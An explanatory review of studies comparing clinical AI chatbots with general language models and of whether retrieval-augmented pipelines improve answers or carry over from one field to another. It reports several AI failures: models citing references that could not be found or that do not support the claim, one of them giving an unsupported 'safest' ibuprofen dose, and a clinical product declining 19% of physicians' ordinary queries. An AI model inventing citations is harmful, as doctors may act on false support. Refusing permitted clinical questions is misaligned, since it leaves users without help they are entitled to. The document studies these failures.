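For each case, software turned the physician's reply into a list of criteria, about six on average, with weights from −10 to 10. Positive weights reward facts that the answer should include, and negative weights penalise errors. The score is:

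case score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Scores below 0 count as 0. Suppose a list has three positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and an 8-point penalty for recommending antibiotics for a viral infection. An answer that meets the first two criteria but also recommends antibiotics scores (10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20, or 40%. A model's overall score is the average over all cases, not the share of correct answers.

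OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by newer models, came first with 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan M3 from the Chinese company Baichuan, scored 25.6%. It trailed the best general models but beat many others, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%). Yan and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that general models consistently outperform medical ones. The models also differed in size and age, so the ranking does not show how medical training affected any of them.

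OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading and could have favoured OpenAI's models, but it gave itself only 13.8%, so any favouritism was not simple. More seriously, its scores only loosely matched those of physicians, with a correlation of 0.54 across 50 cases, which makes them reliable enough for large gaps between models but not for small ones. A model could also lose marks for sound advice that differed from the physician's reply.

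Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of failure in the 100 lowest-scoring cases of each leading model. Between 35% and 48% of the errors came from neglecting the patient's circumstances, such as another illness or a reason to avoid a drug. Another 22% to 32% came from applying a guideline too broadly. Invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for no more than about 8%. If this classification is right, giving the models more documents would not fix most of the failures, and adding guidelines could lead them to apply guidelines too broadly more often. In a small test on cases from January 2026, retrieval raised GPT-5.2's score by only a third of a point, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B gained almost seven points.

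### The Nature Medicine study

The argument reached a wider public in June 2026, when Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine*. They tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that doctors already use and that are sold on the strength of their medical sources. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Oermann wanted to know whether retrieval from such sources improved answers.

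The team used three sets of questions. MedQA supplied 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench, a benchmark made by OpenAI, supplied 500 tasks that AI models graded against criteria written with physicians. The remaining 100 were real queries that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians, who did not know which system had written which answer, marked the replies to these from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three physicians marked each reply. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise online, gives the scores:

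| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summary | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models led on all three tests, though on MedQA Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. On the real queries, the general models did better on most individual questions as well as on average, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems, but their written comments often mentioned safety-relevant omissions in OpenEvidence's answers.

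UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. Its average score depends heavily on how reviewers marked these refusals. If each refusal received the lowest mark of 1, its other answers averaged about 3.7, level with the general models. A doctor who gets no answer can look elsewhere, so a low mark for declining to answer may not reflect how much harm it does.

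### The companies' objections and the reply

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and an apology. Its main objection was possible contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public and general models may have seen the questions and answers in training. Daniel Nadler, the company's chief executive, said OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, found in the published review record that the study's peer reviewers had raised a related worry, that the benchmarks, their scoring and the models had too many origins in common. Oermann's team added the 100 real queries in response to the reviewers.

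Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that HealthBench is scored by language models, which tend to favour answers resembling their own. OpenEvidence gave an example in which it lost 20% of the marks for leaving out a particular email header. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did lead HealthBench by almost nine points, having come second on the other two tests. But Gemini and Claude, which OpenAI did not make, also beat both clinical products on HealthBench by more than 14 points.

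Contamination cannot explain the result on the real queries, because those queries were never public. OpenEvidence has not always avoided exam scores itself. Kucharski points out that the company announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that its new Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026, three months after the dispute began.

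Critics objected to the sample of real queries. There were only 100, all from doctors at one institution who had chosen to ask a GPT system. The researchers published examples and their marking scheme but not the full set, and OpenEvidence complained that they had not explained how they chose the queries. UpToDate's owner added that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. Ghassemi thought that the physicians' marks would favour general models because those models write more fluently. Even so, she and Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who studies medical AI, found the real queries the most convincing part of the study.

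OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing medical AI at NYU and that the paper appeared after the company declined. The team had first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. An undisclosed interest could have influenced the choice of queries, but it is harder to see how it could have swayed physicians who didn't know whose answers they were marking.

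### The opposite result from OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the study came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) published it within the month as *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that doctors had asked on OpenEvidence's platform in one week of June, lightly reworded to protect privacy. Physicians in the relevant specialty compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which systems had produced them. The 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons, judging which answer was better on accuracy and four other qualities.

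The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons

Ties count toward the total number of comparisons but not as wins or losses. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equally accurate in the rest. The win difference for that pair is 45.0 − 14.7, or 30.3 percentage points. A system's overall figure is the average of its results against the other three systems, weighted equally.

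On accuracy, OpenEvidence had an overall win difference of 24.7 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), while Claude and Gemini were close to zero and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1. An answer could win by being only somewhat better, and both answers in a pair could be true or both false, so these figures don't show how much more often OpenEvidence was right. When only "much better" counted as a win, its margin fell to 9.6 points.

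OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and her co-authors are not affiliated with the company. They fixed the analysis in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings. These steps reduce the risk of bias in the analysis more than in the choice of questions and graders. The company emailed 12,000 physicians and only 1.8% responded, so those who took part may not be typical.

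The researchers checked some of these worries. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 22.6 points among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, compared with 33.8 among account holders. On 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from the company's platform, its lead was 14.1 points (with a wide interval of 3.3 to 25.3), smaller than on the company's own questions.

Another result suggests that general impressions influenced the ratings. Graders in the main analysis saw the text of each answer without its citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest margin in their ratings, 38.8 points, was for source quality. Some answers may have named guidelines or trials in the text. The graders may also have assumed that an answer they liked had good sources.

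### Why the two studies disagree

| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, asked of NYU's GPT system | 620, asked of OpenEvidence |
| Physician graders | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Task for graders | Mark each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
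| How researchers reached OpenEvidence | Typed in each question by hand | Sent questions through a software interface |
| Web search for general models | Not mentioned in press accounts | On |

In both studies, the best results came from the kind of system that doctors had originally chosen for those questions. Doctors may use different tools for different problems, and OpenEvidence has had years to adapt to what its users ask. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and those in the other study were far longer. However, the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print are all no longer than a sentence.

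Both studies included HealthBench questions, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the different results. OpenEvidence lost by a wide margin when AI models graded its answers against fixed criteria and won when physicians chose between pairs of answers. The two teams may have drawn different questions, but the grading method probably mattered too. Bias among the physicians OpenEvidence recruited is a less likely explanation, because the three general models also generally ranked OpenEvidence first when Feng and colleagues asked them to judge the same pairs. The models disagreed with the physicians about the other places.

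Newer general models don't explain the reversal either. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence may have changed between the studies, but it has no public version numbers that would show this. How researchers accessed it may also have mattered. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested clinical products both by typing in questions and through software interfaces. Wherever they had both results, the product scored worse with typed questions, though they ran the typed tests a few weeks earlier.

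Wu and colleagues provide a third comparison in the July 2026 update of their study. They took 100 cases from requests that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, wrote 1,000 variations on them, and had specialists rate how harmful each possible action or omission would be. Palmer reports that four clinical products, including OpenEvidence, gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, while the general models did so in 8.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Neither OpenEvidence nor NYU supplied these questions, which makes this better evidence for the clinical products than the survey of OpenEvidence's own queries.

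### Why product comparisons don't isolate grounding

A product such as OpenEvidence consists of a language model, a corpus, a retriever, hidden instructions and a way of presenting answers, and any of these could explain why it does better or worse than another product. Suppose a clinical product runs on a model that scores 60 alone and 75 with the company's corpus. A newer general model that scores 80 would outscore it, even though the corpus added 15 points. The comparison would not show whether the same corpus could also improve the newer model. Companies keep their base models secret, so researchers can't correct for differences between them. Oermann's team acknowledged that for this reason they could not say why the clinical products did worse.

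The prompts also differed. When Wu and colleagues added instructions to give complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse, probably because the products already had instructions tailored to medicine. The clinical products still did better as a group, but part of their usual advantage must come from these built-in instructions. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little medical prompting and suggest that tuning the prompt for each model might improve the results.

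An answer's length can influence graders even when the layout is identical, as it was in the survey by Feng and colleagues. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and came last on accuracy. OpenEvidence's accuracy margin was 35.9 points when its answer was longer and 17.2 points when it was shorter. The general models in that survey could also search the web, so OpenEvidence's win does not show how much a model gains from having access to documents.

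Researchers would need to test each clinical product against a no-retrieval baseline to measure the effect of grounding. Jeong and colleagues did the equivalent for medical training by comparing each medically trained model with the base model it was built from. A hospital choosing between two finished products needs such a test less, because it will get the complete product either way.

Some doctors use both kinds of system. Rodman, a researcher on the Stanford comparison, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. But even simple lookups need checking. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence's errors about medicines included a dangerously high dose.

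## Two views on whether gains in one field carry over to another

Most of the trials so far tested medical systems, so a tax office or an engineering firm would want to know how much of the benefit it could expect. One view is that grounding teaches a general skill, so work done for medicine should also help with tax. Another is that gains depend on the details of each field, and developers have to test for them again whenever they move to a new one.

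### The general-skill view

The general-skill view holds that a grounded system answers questions using steps that aren't specific to medicine. It finds the relevant passage, keeps its answer within that passage, and detects when it has too little information to answer.

The argument also depends on training improving the general ability, not just teaching a shortcut. If the right passage in a medical training set is nearly always the one with the most numbers, a model could learn to look for numbers, which would not help it with case law. The new field must also require the same ability. Surveys reported by Verberne and colleagues give this premise some support. Professional searchers in law, recruitment, healthcare and patents all liked Boolean queries, which combine terms with AND, OR and NOT, and all needed to organise and reuse their searches.

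### The local-effect view

Supporters of the local-effect view can accept that the steps are the same in every field, but they argue that success at each step depends on the questions people ask, the documents, the expected style of answer and the retriever's training, all of which differ between fields.

A retriever trained on web searches, for example, has learned which web pages go with which questions. *SciRet* (2026) reports that a re-ranker trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions, made searches of COVID-19 research papers less precise, although the test used only 15 questions at each of three corpus sizes. BM25, an older method based on shared words, isn't trained on matched questions and pages, so it avoids this problem. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which BM25 was a strong and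 sometimes dominant method in fields that the trained retrievers had not been trained on, and reports a similar pattern for Indian government regulations.

The local-effect view also assumes that the parts of a system interact. A re-ranker might help a weak retriever but make a good one's ranking worse. If so, a builder can't assemble the best system from parts that each did well elsewhere.

### What each view predicts

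One view could be right about recipes and the other about trained skills, so each candidate for transfer needs its own prediction:

| What might transfer | General-skill view | Local-effect view |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | A pipeline chosen in one field is close to the best in others | A search in the new field finds a clearly better one |
| Trained skill | Medical training improves the use of tax documents almost as much as tax training does (transfer ratio near 1) | The ratio is near 0 or negative |
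| Factual habit | A model trained to admit ignorance about medicine makes fewer false statements on other subjects | It keeps guessing elsewhere, or declines questions it could answer |
| Safe behaviour | Care with drug doses extends to investment advice, and refusals of harmful requests survive training in a new field | Care stays within one field, and training in a new field can weaken refusals |

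Researchers can test whether the trained skill carries over by fine-tuning models on general question sets and testing them in specialist fields, as *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) does. They can check whether the factual habit carries over by training models for accuracy on some subjects and measuring their accuracy on others.

The general-skill view is weakest when applied to safe behaviour. A model that gets better at following documents in general will probably also get better at following harmful ones, so even a skill that transfers perfectly could make misuse easier.

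### A bound from learning theory

Researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. A spam filter trained on one group's email, for instance, may do worse on a new user's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do, a classifier being a program that sorts inputs into categories. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is:

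target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between domains + λ

Source error is the classifier's error rate in the field it was trained for, and target error is its error rate in the new field. λ (lambda) is the sum of these two error rates for the single classifier that does best across both fields.

Two classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one field than in the other. The distance between the fields is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate among all pairs of classifiers of the kind under study, so it lies between 0 and 2. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a program to guess which field an input came from. If the program can do no better than chance, classifiers of that kind cannot distinguish the fields.

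Suppose a developer uses medical examples to train a checker that decides whether a passage supports a claim, then applies it to tax. The checker is wrong on 10% of medical claims, and the distance between the two fields is 0.2. The best single checker for both fields would be wrong on 3% of medical claims and 4% of tax claims, so λ is 0.07. Adding the medical error rate, half the distance, and λ gives a maximum error rate on tax of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.27. The actual rate could be much lower, because the bound covers the worst case. If the distance were 1.2, the bound would be 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.77, which wouldn't help the developer because guessing at random would be wrong only about half the time.

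λ is large when similar inputs need different answers. A medical checker should reject a passage from a superseded guideline, but a question about a 2019 tax return calls for the rules of 2019. If no single checker can handle both, good results in medicine are no guarantee for tax. A more flexible kind of checker could learn both rules, but flexibility can also increase the distance, because it allows more pairs of checkers that might disagree. In these terms, the general-skill view holds that both the distance and λ are usually small, and the local-effect view that at least one of them is often large.

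Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of other types of product, then tried them on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the distance from clothing was by itself well above 0.5, too large for the bound to be useful. But classifiers trained on more distant products did make more errors on clothing, as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that data from the old field can stop being useful. With values close to those in the experiment, a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled examples from the new field would do better to ignore the old field's data, however much there was.

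The proof applies to classifiers that choose between two labels. It relies on the fact that two classifiers can't disagree with each other more often than the sum of their disagreements with a third. A written answer about peanuts can be incomplete, partly true or equally good in several wordings, so it has no single label to match. The distance estimate also requires a limited class of classifiers, whereas a language model has billions of weights and has usually been trained on text from both fields before anyone grounds it. The bound therefore can't be used to estimate a chatbot's error rate, but it does suggest checking, when a transfer fails, whether the inputs looked different and whether the new field required different answers.

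### RAGSmith

In *RAGSmith*, Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) looked for the best retrieval pipeline for each of six subjects. They divided the pipeline into nine stages, such as rewording the question, re-ranking the passages and revising the answer, with several options at most stages, giving 46,080 possible pipelines. For each subject, they wrote 100 questions on Wikipedia articles and ran a genetic search, which tries some pipelines, keeps the best, then recombines and alters them. Each search tried about 100 pipelines.

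Each pipeline's score was the average of its search quality and its answer quality. The researchers compared the pipelines with a plain one that used vector search (matching text by the similarity of the lists of numbers that represent it) and none of the extra techniques. The table also gives the share of questions that required interpretation.

| Subject | Interpretation questions | Plain pipeline | Best pipeline | Relative gain |
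|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 37% | 0.832 | 0.889 | 6.9% |
| Mathematics | 34% | 0.831 | 0.873 | 5.1% |
| Finance | 51% | 0.855 | 0.893 | 4.4% |
| Law | 49% | 0.863 | 0.893 | 3.5% |
| Medicine | 53% | 0.872 | 0.889 | 1.9% |
| Defence industry | 46% | 0.866 | 0.876 | 1.2% |

In all six subjects, the best pipeline used vector search and had the model criticise and revise its own answer as a final step. Every winning pipeline also re-ranked the passages and added related text to them, though the methods varied. None summarised the passages before giving them to the model. All except those for medicine and defence searched with several versions of the question. Labelling each passage with its place in the article worked best only in mathematics, and defence was the only subject where retrieving a fixed number of passages worked better than setting a minimum similarity score.

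Kartal and colleagues call vector search plus revision a robust backbone. However, they didn't test transfer directly, by running one subject's winning pipeline on another subject. All six corpora also came from the same encyclopedia, so vector search may have won every time because the articles share a style. It might do worse on contracts or government regulations.

The reported gains are probably too high. The researchers describe no separate set of questions for the final scores, and the pipeline that scores best out of 100 on one set of questions probably does so partly by luck. The gain of 0.010 in defence could be mostly luck. The published search scores for the winning pipelines in law and medicine are also identical on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

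Even taken at face value, the gains from tailoring the pipeline to each subject are small. In every subject, the same plain pipeline reached at least 93% of the best score found. This gives some support to the general-skill view, at least for encyclopedia articles.

### Question type or subject?

Kartal and colleagues think the mix of questions helps explain why some subjects gained more than others. The average gain was 6.0% in the two subjects where less than 40% of questions required interpretation, and 2.8% in the four where more than 45% did. They argue that better retrieval can supply a missing fact but helps less with questions that require inference.

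A simpler explanation, which fits the figures at least as well, is that the gain depended largely on how low the plain pipeline started, since the best pipelines all finished between 0.873 and 0.893. Across the six subjects, the gain has a correlation of −0.89 with the starting score and −0.67 with the share of interpretation questions. Six subjects are too few to show which explanation is right, and a low starting score, even one that is low by chance, automatically makes the gain look bigger.

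The question-type explanation fits the answer-quality scores poorly. Medicine had the most interpretation questions but the second-largest gain in answer quality, 4.2%. Computer science gained only 1.8% on that measure, and most of its overall improvement came from a 12.5% gain in search quality.

If gains depend on the type of question rather than the field, the developers of a tax helpline that mostly gets factual queries might learn more from a drug-information service than from a system that analyses tax disputes. To test this, researchers would have to keep the mix of questions the same while changing the field.

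### Predicting what will work in a new field

*Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design* (Orlova, Gubina and colleagues, 2026) did this within three fields of chemistry: a family of antibiotics, metal complexes, and nanozymes (nanomaterials that act like enzymes). Each field had 50 questions, ten of each of the same five types, and the researchers ran 648 pipelines on each set. Re-ranking tended to lower scores for antibiotics and metal complexes, even though every winning pipeline in RAGSmith used it.

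The researchers then trained a statistical model on one field's results and used it to predict scores in another. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. R² was between 0.57 and 0.92 when the model predicted how often a pipeline would find a correct document, but between −1.69 and 0.76 when it predicted one measure of similarity between the system's answers and the reference answers. So even with the same mix of questions, results in one field did not always predict results in another.

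A recipe can transfer even when R² is negative. If every pipeline scores 10 points lower in the new field, the predictions will all be 10 points too high, but the same pipeline will still be best. Orlova and colleagues checked this by using results from antibiotics and metal complexes to choose pipelines for nanozymes. The chosen pipelines performed close to the best they had found by trying all 648. RAGSmith lacks a direct test like this. The result favours the general-skill view, but only for transfer between branches of chemistry where the documents are research papers.

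DataRobot's *Silver bullets* covers a wider range of material. The company picked 23 pipelines that had the best combinations of accuracy and speed on average across four datasets, including questions about music and finance, then ran them on four new datasets. On average they achieved about 75% of what a search of roughly 1,000 trials did on a measure that combines accuracy and speed. The figure was 92% for a biology dataset but only 46% for one called PhantomWiki. The 23 also did better at first on the new datasets than pipelines picked for their results on a single old one. A pipeline that has done well in several fields is therefore a better choice for reuse than the winner in any one of them.

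The scoring method can also change which pipeline looks best. In *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Orbach, Eytan and colleagues (2025) ran 162 pipelines on five datasets: AI papers, biomedical texts, IBM product manuals and two sets of Wikipedia questions. When a language model judged whether answers were correct, the best pipeline for every dataset used Llama 3.1 8B to write them. When answers were scored by the share of the reference answer's words they contained, pipelines that used one of two other models did better. Two teams in different fields could therefore choose different models just because they scored answers differently.

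Orbach and colleagues also found that local testing can require few trials. On questions held back from the search, trying about 10 pipelines gave results as good as trying all 162, even when the researchers picked the 10 at random. They chose pipelines for the AI papers and the product manuals using fewer than 50 questions for each. Even if the local-effect view is right about recipes, a team entering a new field may be able to find a suitable recipe with only a few dozen good questions and about ten trial runs.

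## Whether retrieved medical evidence improves the answer

Kim and colleagues tested whether retrieval improves answers by giving GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B the same 200 medical questions with and without retrieved passages. Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and half were case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Eighteen medical experts then traced the evidence from the search to the 800 finished answers, making 80,482 judgements in all. The search stage accounted for 30,784 of these, because medical students checked each of the 1,924 must-have statements against all 16 passages retrieved for its question.

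### From search to answer

Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, meaning that they supported at least one must-have statement, even in part. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. On average, the 16 passages covered 53.6% of the must-have statements for patients' questions but only 27.8% for exam-style ones. An exam case describes symptoms and leaves the reader to work out the diagnosis, so the most useful text may not closely resemble the question.

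GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages that the search had found, and Llama cited 27.4%. Of the passages they cited, 41.3% of GPT-4o's and 43.0% of Llama's were relevant. No retrieved passage matched 11.1% of GPT-4o's references or 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

Both models did slightly worse with retrieval on every measure of the final answers:

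| Change with retrieval (percentage points) | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have fact | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Must-have facts included | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Correct choices on 308 exam-style questions | −0.6 | −3.6 |

The largest change was in the share of GPT-4o's answers with no false statement, which fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, or 12 fewer answers out of 200. Some or all of that drop could be chance, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual. The results are therefore stronger evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to help than that it did harm.

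### How a relevant-looking passage misleads

In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a pharmacokinetic study, which measures how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The study used a 400 mg dose but did not address which dose is safe. Because the drug and dose match, a reader who opened the citation might not notice that it doesn't support the claim.

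Another question was whether poison ivy is contagious. The retriever returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama worked them into its answer. Few readers would be fooled, but the example shows that a weak model does little to filter out irrelevant search results. When Llama's statements cited relevant passages, 94.0% were true, compared with 85.3% when they cited irrelevant ones. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% against 95.2%.

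Retrieval also led the models to leave out facts they had supplied without it. Where the search had missed the evidence for a must-have fact, Llama's completeness score fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. Where the models had found and cited the evidence, completeness rose by 5.2 points for Llama and 3.1 for GPT-4o. That rise is harder to interpret, because a model is unlikely to cite a passage for a fact it leaves out.

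*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a similar problem in an assistant that runs a small Google model on an Android device for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant named three suitable drugs when asked how to treat a pregnant woman with "severe nausea". When the question used the clinical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the assistant answered only that "an antiemetic" would be given. The second search had returned a definition and a student exercise, although the corpus contained the right passage.

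### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tried an established remedy for each failure. For poor searches, they used query reformulation. The model first answers the question without any passages, and the software searches with the model's answer and reasoning instead of the question. A question that lists symptoms might then lead to a search that names a suspected disease. The model writes its final answer from the original question and the new passages.

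The second remedy, an evidence filter, removes irrelevant passages. To build it, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the students' verdicts for 3,200 question-passage pairs. The filter screens the top 256 passages and gives the model the highest-ranked ones that it classifies as useful. If it keeps none, the model answers without passages.

Both remedies can go wrong. In one child's case, the model first suspected parvovirus B19, so the search looked for that and missed the evidence for the true diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection. The filter was far from perfect too. Its F1 score, which combines the share of kept passages that are relevant (precision) with the share of relevant passages that it keeps (recall), was 0.62 out of 1:

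F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4o, without training for the task, managed only 0.44.

The researchers tested the improved pipeline on new material, starting with 2,374 questions from five medical question sets. They ran nine models, here in order of their scores without retrieval:

| Model | Without retrieval | Change with ordinary retrieval | Change with improved pipeline |
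|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The improved pipeline beat ordinary retrieval for all nine, but the two strongest models still scored highest with no retrieval. GPT-5.4's 2.6-point loss with ordinary retrieval is clear (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.9), but its 1.0-point loss with the improved pipeline could be due to chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter alone added 3.9 points and reformulation alone added 4.8, and their gains overlapped somewhat.

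The pattern was similar on 1,278 published diagnostic puzzles from the JAMA medical journals. GPT-5.4's score fell 5.0 points with ordinary retrieval and 1.0 point with the improved pipeline, while Llama-3.1-8B's score rose 5.0 points with the improved pipeline.

Scores improved, but the citations were still unreliable. Experts checked 27 of the JAMA cases that Llama-3.1-8B had answered and found that 36.3% of the passages it cited with the improved pipeline were irrelevant.

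In the last test, the models listed possible diagnoses from 2,019 hospital dermatology records. With the improved pipeline, Llama-3.1-8B's first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis in 54.7% of cases, up 10.5 percentage points. Dermatologists then reviewed its lists for 40 of the patients without knowing which method had produced them. They found an appropriate diagnosis among the first three suggestions in 85.0% of cases with the improved pipeline and 72.5% without retrieval.

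But the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases under every approach. The sample is too small to show that the three approaches are equally safe, since the true miss rate for each could be from about 6% to 30%. The results do show that a list can contain more plausible diagnoses and still omit a severe or urgent one.

### Why stronger models gained less

Across the nine models, those that scored higher without retrieval tended to gain less from the improved pipeline (a correlation of −0.94). Kim and colleagues suggest, as do supporters of general-purpose models, that a strong model already knows most of the material. Good passages would then add little, while bad ones could still mislead it. The cardiology trial by Tarabanis and colleagues showed the same trend, although every model gained at least slightly, perhaps because the researchers had assembled the corpus for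 that specialty.

The filter may also have limited how much retrieval helped the strongest models. The same fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B selected the passages for all nine models, so GPT-5.4 received only what a weaker model had kept. A filter as capable as GPT-5.4 might have discarded fewer useful passages. The comparison therefore doesn't show the most that retrieval could help a strong model.

Ren found a similar trend with Google's Gemma models and a corpus of 87 guideline documents on maternal and newborn care. On HealthBench questions, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. Without retrieval, the smaller model scored about 0.05 and the larger about 0.26, so the larger model's score had further to fall. A language model graded these answers.

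Systems could retrieve only when the model needs help, but that need is hard to detect. Ren tried several minimum similarity scores, like the one in Almanac, on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The strictest minimum kept only 24% of the passages with complete, specific information, and most of the passages it kept did not meet that standard. In a separate test on 300 questions with another small model, the similarity score was no better than chance at identifying the questions where retrieval helped.

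### The opposite pattern in MRAG

Li and Zhu (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *MRAG*. Retrieval raised the average score of each of the eight models they tested on five English multiple-choice sets. GPT-4o's rose from 80.2% to 85.2%. They also compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two of the sets and found that the benefit grew slightly with size. They think larger models are better at using retrieved documents in their reasoning.

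The corpus can't explain the difference from the Yale results, because the two teams used nearly the same one, except that the Yale team added guidelines. The questions explain more of it. Three of the five sets in MRAG come from medical exams. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, consist of questions that their makers wrote from research papers, many of which are in PubMed. Averaging the three exam sets separately gives a different picture:

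| Model | Gain on exam sets | Gain on PubMedQA | Gain on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.6 | +21.1 | +2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.2 | +32.0 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | +30.9 | +8.6 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.6 | +38.3 | +17.4 |
| Meditron 70B (a medical model) | −0.8 | +10.0 | +8.4 |

On exam questions, the two studies found similarly small gains for GPT-4o, 0.6 points in one and 0.2 in the other. The large gains came from PubMedQA, where the retriever could often find the abstract on which the question was based. Li and Zhu report that PubMedQA scores were highest with one or two passages and fell as less relevant ones were added.

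Finding the right abstract doesn't fully explain the improvement, because GPT-3.5's accuracy on PubMedQA still rose from 36.7% to 57.4% when it could search only Wikipedia. The starting score was barely better than guessing, since the possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Retrieved text may have made the model more likely to answer yes or no rather than maybe.

The size comparison also covers a different range of model ability from the Yale study. Li and Zhu call their models Qwen2.5, but an appendix lists the largest as the older Qwen1.5-72B. Without retrieval, it scored 55.6% on MedQA, one of the exam sets. In the Yale study, even the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 67.2% on a sample from the same set. Both trends could therefore be real. Very weak models may be unable to use a retrieved passage. As models improve, they may gain more from retrieval, until most passages add nothing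 to what they learned in training. Testing this would require running the full range of models on one set of questions with one pipeline.

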